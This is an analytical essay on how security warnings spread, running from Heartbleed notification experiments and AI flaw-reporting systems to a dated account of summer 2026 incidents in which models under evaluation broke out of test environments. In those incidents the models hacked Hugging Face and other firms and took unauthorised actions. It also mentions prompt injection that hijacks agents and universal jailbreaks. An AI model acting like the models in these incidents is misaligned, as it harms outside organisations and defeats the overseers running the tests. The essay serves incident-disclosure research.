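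After 7 April, almost anyone who ran a server could have heard about Heartbleed. The 500 most popular sites had all patched within 48 hours. But 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable then, and about 3% remained so nearly two months later.

### Hearing a warning and acting on it

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes the disclosure of a new flaw from notification, which warns people whose systems still have a known one. Researchers can test notification in controlled experiments because they can scan the internet for vulnerable machines and choose at random which owners to warn.

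Durumeric and colleagues ran such an experiment three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement. They looked up the abuse-reporting address for each vulnerable machine in public registration records, leaving out devices that their owners probably could not patch. They then randomly divided the contacts into two groups. Each contact in the first group received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide. The second group received the same kind of email on 7 May.

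Just before the second group's emails went out, 39.5% of contacts in the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% in the second. The difference suggests that about a third of those who patched in the first group did so because of the email and the rest would have patched anyway.

The emails probably helped more by listing vulnerable machines than by warning operators about Heartbleed. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about the bug and had done some repairs. They most often explained that they did not directly control the remaining machines, or that their own scans had missed them. These 17 are a small sample of those who replied. Of the contacts who never replied, 59% had patched something within three weeks, so silence did not reliably indicate inaction.

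*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) then compared ways to warn network operators about industrial control equipment exposed to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and misconfigured servers that attackers use to magnify their attacks. The researchers emailed some operators directly. For others, they asked either the operator's national computer emergency response team or US-CERT, the US government's team, to pass the warning on. The table gives the share of operators who had fixed at least one machine after two days.

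| Route of the warning | Firewall gaps | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed email straight to the operator | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Through the operator's national team | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Through US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The operators assigned to US-CERT did no better than those who received no warning. Li and colleagues suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded the reports, and one national team on its list confirmed receiving nothing. This is unusually clear evidence of a hub failing to forward reports, because the researchers knew exactly what they had sent it and could measure the result.

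Even direct warnings had a limited effect. After two weeks, at most 18% of operators had fixed anything, though that was two to three times the share in the comparison groups. No notification route made a difference for the attack-magnifying servers. Some emails linked to a website with instructions, but fewer than 40% of the operators who visited it made a repair. Translating the emails did not help, and some recipients suspected that a message in their own language from an American university was a scam.

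A second email, sent a month after the first, had no measurable effect, although the standard epidemic model predicts more repairs after a second round. But both emails came from the same sender, so the experiment does not show whether a warning from a second, independent source would have helped.

In another experiment, described in *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), only 5.8% of 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites reached their recipients. When an owner did read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Together, these figures imply that about 2% of the reports sent led to a repair. Better contact details could raise that figure a great deal, but probably not to 40%, since owners with working addresses may also be more careful about security than those without.

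These experiments suggest splitting the pass-on probability T into the chances that someone sends the report, that it arrives, and that the recipient reads it. T does not cover whether the recipient then makes a repair. An operator can patch a server without telling anyone, or forward a warning and leave its own server vulnerable.

### Flaws that several AI models share

Models can share a flaw because one descends from the other. A derivative may keep the weakness of its base model, but further training can change that weakness, so the derivative's developer has to test for it. Models with no common ancestor can also share flaws, perhaps because their developers used similar methods and data. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points to universal flaws that can affect many general-purpose systems at once. Even a complete family tree of AI models would not show everyone who needs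 a report of such a flaw.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and definitions of a reportable flaw differed. Eight of the systems had some way to coordinate with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors. The survey could have missed confidential exchanges, such as the sharing of jailbreaks among members of the Frontier Model Forum. Even so, a researcher who finds a flaw in five companies' models cannot count on one company to tell the other four, and may have to fill in five different forms.

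Their proposed solution, also called FLARE-AI, is a single online form with six required fields. It produces a machine-readable report and, if the reporter wishes, sends it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The form does not need to store the report. It would work as a hub, so reports could reach a company's rivals without that company first deciding whether to help them.

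Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and tested early versions of the form with security researchers. They have not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, and they leave extending it to flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data for later. The recipients they list are mostly developers and coordinators, so businesses that use the models would still learn of a flaw only if one of those recipients told them.

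A reporter also needs a company that will accept the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that covered AI flaws, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, and 17% accepted reports of false statements by a model.

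Some companies have since widened their programmes. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm, even if they are not conventional security flaws. One example is text that reliably takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak data. Jailbreaks are outside this programme's scope, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, though the company runs private programmes for certain kinds of harm. One of these offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The money encourages people to report such a jailbreak to OpenAI, but other companies may not hear about it even if it also works on their models.

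Reporting programmes can also restrict what finders tell others. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to any third party until it confirms in writing that they may. The same policy leaves them free to report similar vulnerabilities, which seems to allow a researcher who finds the same weakness in another company's model to report it to that company. A researcher who tests many companies' models is a hub, and the wording of such clauses affects how much of their knowledge they can share.

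### Reaching people who downloaded a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often fix it for every customer at once, and it has their contact details. If the developer publishes the weights instead, each user has to fix or replace their own copy. The developer may not know who the users are, and the internet's public registration records, which supplied the addresses for the Heartbleed emails, do not show who runs which model.

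Reports from deployers also have trouble reaching developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers of open models cannot easily see what goes wrong when others use those models. They argue that incident reporting should cover every company involved in deploying a model, so that a business that sees a failure in a downloaded model could report it even if the original developer knew nothing about it.

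The chain from a model's original developer to its deployers can be long. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. If each developer warned only those who built directly on its model, and each warning had a 50% chance of getting through, a report from IBM would have about a 6% chance of getting four steps down the chain.

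A warning on the original model's page may not spread any better. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the models had no model card, the document that describes a model's uses and risks. When a parent model and its derivative both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long. About 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording that suggested software had generated them. A developer who relies on an automatically generated card could easily leave out a warning from the parent's page.

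Hugging Face could avoid the chain. It records which models descend from which and has an account for each uploader, so it could warn the developers of all the recorded derivatives at once. The message could name each developer's affected models, as the Heartbleed emails listed each operator's vulnerable servers. The records have gaps, since Wei and colleagues could establish family links for only 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, though many of the others may have no relatives. The message also would not reach a company that had adapted a model for its own use and uploaded nothing. That company would have to come across a public notice and recognise the name of a base model it might have chosen years earlier.

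## How the testing incidents of July to September 2026 became known

In each of the testing incidents of summer 2026, AI models under evaluation took unauthorised actions against real computer systems outside the test. Private warnings between companies seldom leave a public record, but several of the organisations involved in these incidents later publicly gave dates for their private messages.

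The incidents came from three sets of tests. OpenAI ran the first, during which its models broke into Hugging Face. Irregular, a start-up, ran the second for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the third, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond what AISI had authorised.

### From Hugging Face to Google

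The first public report was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company had detected a break-in by an autonomous AI agent earlier that week but did not know which model the agent ran on. It had already told law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it had noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. The next day, it concluded that the activity was probably connected with the break-in and told Hugging Face privately. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity when OpenAI contacted it, so it mainly learned from the private message who had caused it.

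OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, all connected with Irregular's test environment. On 27 July, it told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, but reached only two. It published its findings on 30 July.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on 4 August. Meta confirmed an incident of its own the next day, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Sabin (2026) reports in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* that Google confirmed three incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the firm had notified all relevant labs in late July. The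 spokesperson did not say which day Google or Meta was told, but if Irregular sent these notices after Anthropic's message, they went out between 27 and 31 July.

AISI discovered its incident separately. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published the next day. The report gives no date for telling Anthropic, whose model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Before publishing, AISI also told GitHub, a site where developers share code, and worked with it to notify users whom a model had contacted.

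| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | Private or public |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement about a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | Private |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Public |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's tests were probably the source | Private |
| 21 July | OpenAI named its own models | Public |
| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations | Private |
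| 28 July | OpenAI added details to its announcement | Public |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in Irregular's tests | Private |
| Late July | Irregular told Google and Meta | Private |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its three incidents | Public |
| 3 August | AISI told OpenAI | Private |
| By 4 August | AISI told GitHub and contacted other affected parties | Private |
| 4 August | AISI published its report; OpenAI disclosed the incidents in AISI's and Irregular's tests | Public |
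| 5 August | Meta confirmed one incident | Public |
| 14 August | Irregular published its own account | Public |
| 16 September | OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set deadlines for future disclosures | Public |
| 18 September | Google confirmed three incidents | Public |

### The announcement that started a search

Anthropic said in July that OpenAI's announcement had prompted its review, and repeated this a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These statements are stronger evidence for this step in the chain than the order of dates alone.

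Without that announcement, Anthropic's incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic credits the public announcement, although a private message could have had the same effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. This step was therefore a broadcast, which can work without hubs or a low epidemic threshold.

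The epidemic models also assume that the recipient catches the same thing the sender had. OpenAI had described a failure in its own test environment, and Anthropic then found a different failure in Irregular's. OpenAI's announcement only gave Anthropic a reason to search. Another developer could have read it, decided that its own tests were safe and found nothing.

AISI's tests show how differently organisations can respond to public news. The evaluation that led to its incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, and AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It later wrote that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's incident involved an environment that was supposed to be sealed, so its relevance to a test with internet access was less obvious. AISI found its own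 incident through general security monitoring, without a report from anyone else.

After reading OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic found the fault at Irregular and told the company. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about another incident. The dates suggest that Anthropic's message led to Irregular's, especially as Anthropic says Irregular had not known about the fault before the review. OpenAI learned something new from a chain it had started because the report had changed as it passed between the companies. The SIR model does not allow for such changes.

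### What Irregular knew and whom it told

Irregular had links to all four developers, and test records had contained evidence of the problem since April. But Irregular had not noticed the open internet connection, so it could not warn anyone. Its clients had not noticed the connection either, so being a hub did not help Irregular learn of the problem early. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have examined their records more thoroughly.

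Once Irregular knew, it notified other developers quickly. OpenAI heard two days after Anthropic's message, and Google and Meta heard within four days if their notices also came after that message.

These notices were easier to send than a warning about a competitor would have been. Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI needed to know about to investigate. Telling one client about another's failure would have raised confidentiality questions. OpenAI wrote on 4 August that Irregular had also communicated about related incidents at other labs, but by then Anthropic's incidents were public.

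Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, says the firm waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly first, out of respect for their processes. This gave readers good reason to think they already knew every customer involved, but Google did not confirm its incidents until five weeks later. Irregular may have meant only the customers that had come forward by 14 August. CyberScoop relied on the developers' own disclosures to identify the models involved.

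METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, could become another hub. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how OpenAI's models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic and AISI also planned to have METR review their incidents, and Anthropic planned to give METR access to all its transcripts. METR could then compare detailed records from three organisations and notice patterns that none of them could see alone. Its agreements with them would determine what it could tell each about the others. OpenAI said that METR and Redwood would publish the terms of their work for OpenAI.

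### Irregular and its four clients as a network

Irregular and its four clients form a star of five nodes, with Irregular in the middle. Suppose each link works with probability p, and one client discovers a problem. Irregular hears about it with probability p. Each of the other three clients hears with probability p², because both the link to Irregular and the link from Irregular have to work. The average number of other nodes that hear is therefore

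p + 3p²

| Probability p that a link works | Average number of the other four that hear | Chance that all four hear | Average if clients can also tell one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.01% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 6% | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 66% | 4.0 |

At p = 0.1, nine out of ten reports never leave the client that made the discovery, and fewer than 3% reach another client. The hub helps little because it has to be informed of the problem first. A report here has only one route, which ends after two steps even if every link works, whereas in a very large scale-free network it could reach other hubs by many routes.

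All four clients learned about the fault. If each of the four links independently transmitted the report with probability p, the chance of this would be p⁴, which reaches 5% only if p is at least 0.47. The report probably spread because these particular companies were very likely to pass it on, so this case does not support the zero-threshold result.

However, the links were probably not independent. Irregular may have made a single decision to notify every affected client. In that case there were only two decisions, Anthropic's and Irregular's, and with p = 0.5 both companies would share what they knew a quarter of the time. If one of the clients had found the fault in May and told nobody, outsiders might never have known.

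Using a single value of p also ignores large differences between links. Anthropic had a strong reason to tell Irregular, because it needed Irregular's help to investigate and fix the problem, but much less reason to contact Google or Meta directly. The last column of the table assumes that every pair of clients can also exchange reports, with the same probability p. At p = 0.5, this raises the average from 1.25 to 3.4, because a report can take another route when a link fails. All four clients had such links through the Frontier Model Forum, although its sharing agreement does not clearly cover mistakes in test set-ups.

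The shape of the network is of little use for working out how the report started. It is the same whether Anthropic told Irregular, which then told its other three clients, or Irregular discovered the fault and told all four itself. Either way, the average distance between pairs of organisations is 1.6 steps. Only the dates and the companies' own statements distinguish the two cases.

### How much the shared fault explains

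The four developers had similar incidents to report because Irregular's tests shared a fault. Irregular says the fault came from a single evaluation scenario and that it had fixed the problem before Anthropic published on 30 July. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The companies may be using the word "scenario" differently, or Irregular may mean that one scenario exposed a problem that affected several.

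Constantin argues that the incidents are evidence of how developers manage their suppliers, because they all came from one badly configured test environment. They would have been evidence of what models can do if four developers had independently lost control of four models.

That is a fair account of how the models reached the internet in Irregular's tests, but it does not fully explain what they did there. AISI used a different environment and deliberately provided internet access, yet Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's July incidents, again took unauthorised actions. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). By 31 August, it was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems.

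A developer that stopped following the story after July might therefore have checked only its network settings. Digg users mostly ignored a story after deciding not to vote for it, and they lost little because the story stayed the same. But safety reports can change as an investigation proceeds, so hearing about the same incident again may be worthwhile.

All four developers knew about the shared fault by the end of July, and Irregular's notices explain this timing better than the fault itself. The fault cannot explain it because Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April and Google's from May, and each company could have found the problem much earlier by checking its records. OpenAI's announcement could also have prompted several developers to search at once, but OpenAI learned of its own incident in Irregular's tests from Irregular. Google and Meta may have been doing their own searches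 when Irregular contacted them.

The companies also gave different accounts of who was at fault. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A source told Axios that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Disagreements over blame can make companies slower to share a report.

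### Passing the lessons to other testing firms

The private notices reached Irregular's clients, but other testing firms could have made the same mistake. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described preventing internet access during tests as a matter of basic controls. If so, other firms mainly needed a reminder to check their settings. In the same article, Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, thought that even a firm following every existing best practice would probably need new ones, in which case other firms needed details of what had gone wrong.

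Anthropic used its position as a customer to pass on both. By the end of August, it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to confirming before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, telling the model what is out of bounds and monitoring its actions as they happen. It also asked them to check that each task is possible, because models are more likely to look for a way around the rules when a task is impossible.

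In this case, Anthropic is the hub. A testing firm with no link to Irregular can learn from Irregular's mistake because both work for Anthropic. The request also comes from a customer, which gives the firm a stronger reason to act than a news report would.

Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests, and Semafor's source said the company would not restore it until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular was also preparing a white paper on safe testing, to which OpenAI planned to contribute. On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review its arrangements with outside testers, including how they notify it of incidents, and bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other labs. These plans could spread the lessons to many more organisations, but the white paper would arrive too late to prevent mistakes in tests already under way.

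### Why Google's announcement came seven weeks after Anthropic's

Each developer decided for itself when to tell the public, and most took about a week or less.

| Organisation and tests | Learned of the incident | Went public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own tests | 19 July | 21 July | 2 days |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| AISI, its own tests | 28 July | 4 August | 7 days |
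| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Late July | 5 August | About a week |
| Google, Irregular's tests | Late July | 18 September | About seven weeks |

The network cannot explain why Google went public more than six weeks after Meta. Both companies were clients of Irregular, both heard from it in late July, and both had the same kind of news to report.

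Journalists influenced when the public learned about Google's incident. Schoon (2026), in *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*, also reports that Google confirmed it after an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. It is less clear whether journalists influenced the timing of Meta's disclosure, because The Information reported details from unnamed sources at about the time Meta confirmed its incident, and Reuters does not say which came first.

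In a statement to Axios, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. The statement, as Axios quoted it, does not explain why Google had not published earlier. One possible argument for waiting is that an announcement would have done little to protect anyone immediately, because the affected organisations already knew, Irregular had fixed the fault, and its other clients had received their own notices.

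Anthropic's experience is the strongest argument against this. Anthropic began its review because a competitor had published, and the review led to the discovery of Irregular's fault. Google could not know which other company might start a similar review after reading about Google's case. But three developers had already described the fault by 5 August, so a disclosure from Google would probably have added less than the earlier ones did.

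Late disclosure also affects how people understand the earlier reports. Constantin notes that the press had reported the incidents for months as separate breakouts. Reporters had linked three of the developers to Irregular by early August, but the public did not know that a fourth was involved. A government office or a customer assessing the risk from a single testing firm would have underestimated how many developers the fault affected.

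According to Fortune (2026), security researchers, executives and others in the industry also pressed OpenAI to share more of what it had learned from the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face had produced a 23-page report by late July, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original announcement and promised more after an internal review. OpenAI later published the technical report. An early announcement can therefore leave out much of what other developers need, even when it names the company responsible.

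### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of misbehaviour by its models and announced rules for reporting future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

- OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It will publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
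- Cases that need a larger investigation will take longer. This track will generally apply to complex cases involving other organisations.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible incident, and safety and alignment teams then review it. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though security concerns, legal duties or an agreement to give others time to fix a flaw can delay the details.

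These rules address each company's decision whether to publish, which the network model leaves out. They make it harder to keep a case quiet because the decision no longer depends on one manager's judgement. But OpenAI wrote the rules for itself and decides which track a case belongs on. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Axios that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, and that OpenAI hoped its rules would help inform one.

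The deadlines might not have changed much in the summer's most prominent cases. OpenAI published its incident in Irregular's tests four business days after hearing about it, which would have met even the shortest deadline. Google took at least 34 business days, but under OpenAI's rules it could have argued that a case involving a testing firm and three hacked companies belonged on the longest track.

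As with the false police tip, a deadline cannot help until someone notices the incident. The earliest of OpenAI's six cases dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the company disclosed it, but Fried and Sabin do not say how long OpenAI took to recognise the problem.

Outside researchers can also put pressure on this process. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no evidence that they had compromised any of them. On the same day, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, according to ABC News. The timing alone does not show whether either organisation prompted the other to publish.

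### Developers with no known incident

At least one Chinese developer had a similar problem. An August article by EDRM (2026), an organisation for professionals who handle electronic evidence, includes a Moonshot AI model among those that went beyond the limits of their cybersecurity tests. The controls failed differently from those in Irregular's tests, so Moonshot's case is not evidence that the same fault had spread to a fifth developer.

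A developer's silence is weak evidence that it had no incident. It may have searched carefully and found nothing, not searched at all, or found something and told only the organisations affected. Before 18 September, Google had told only the organisations affected, and outsiders could not have distinguished it from a developer with nothing to report. Counting public disclosures therefore overstates the share of incidents that occurred at companies that search their records and publish the results.
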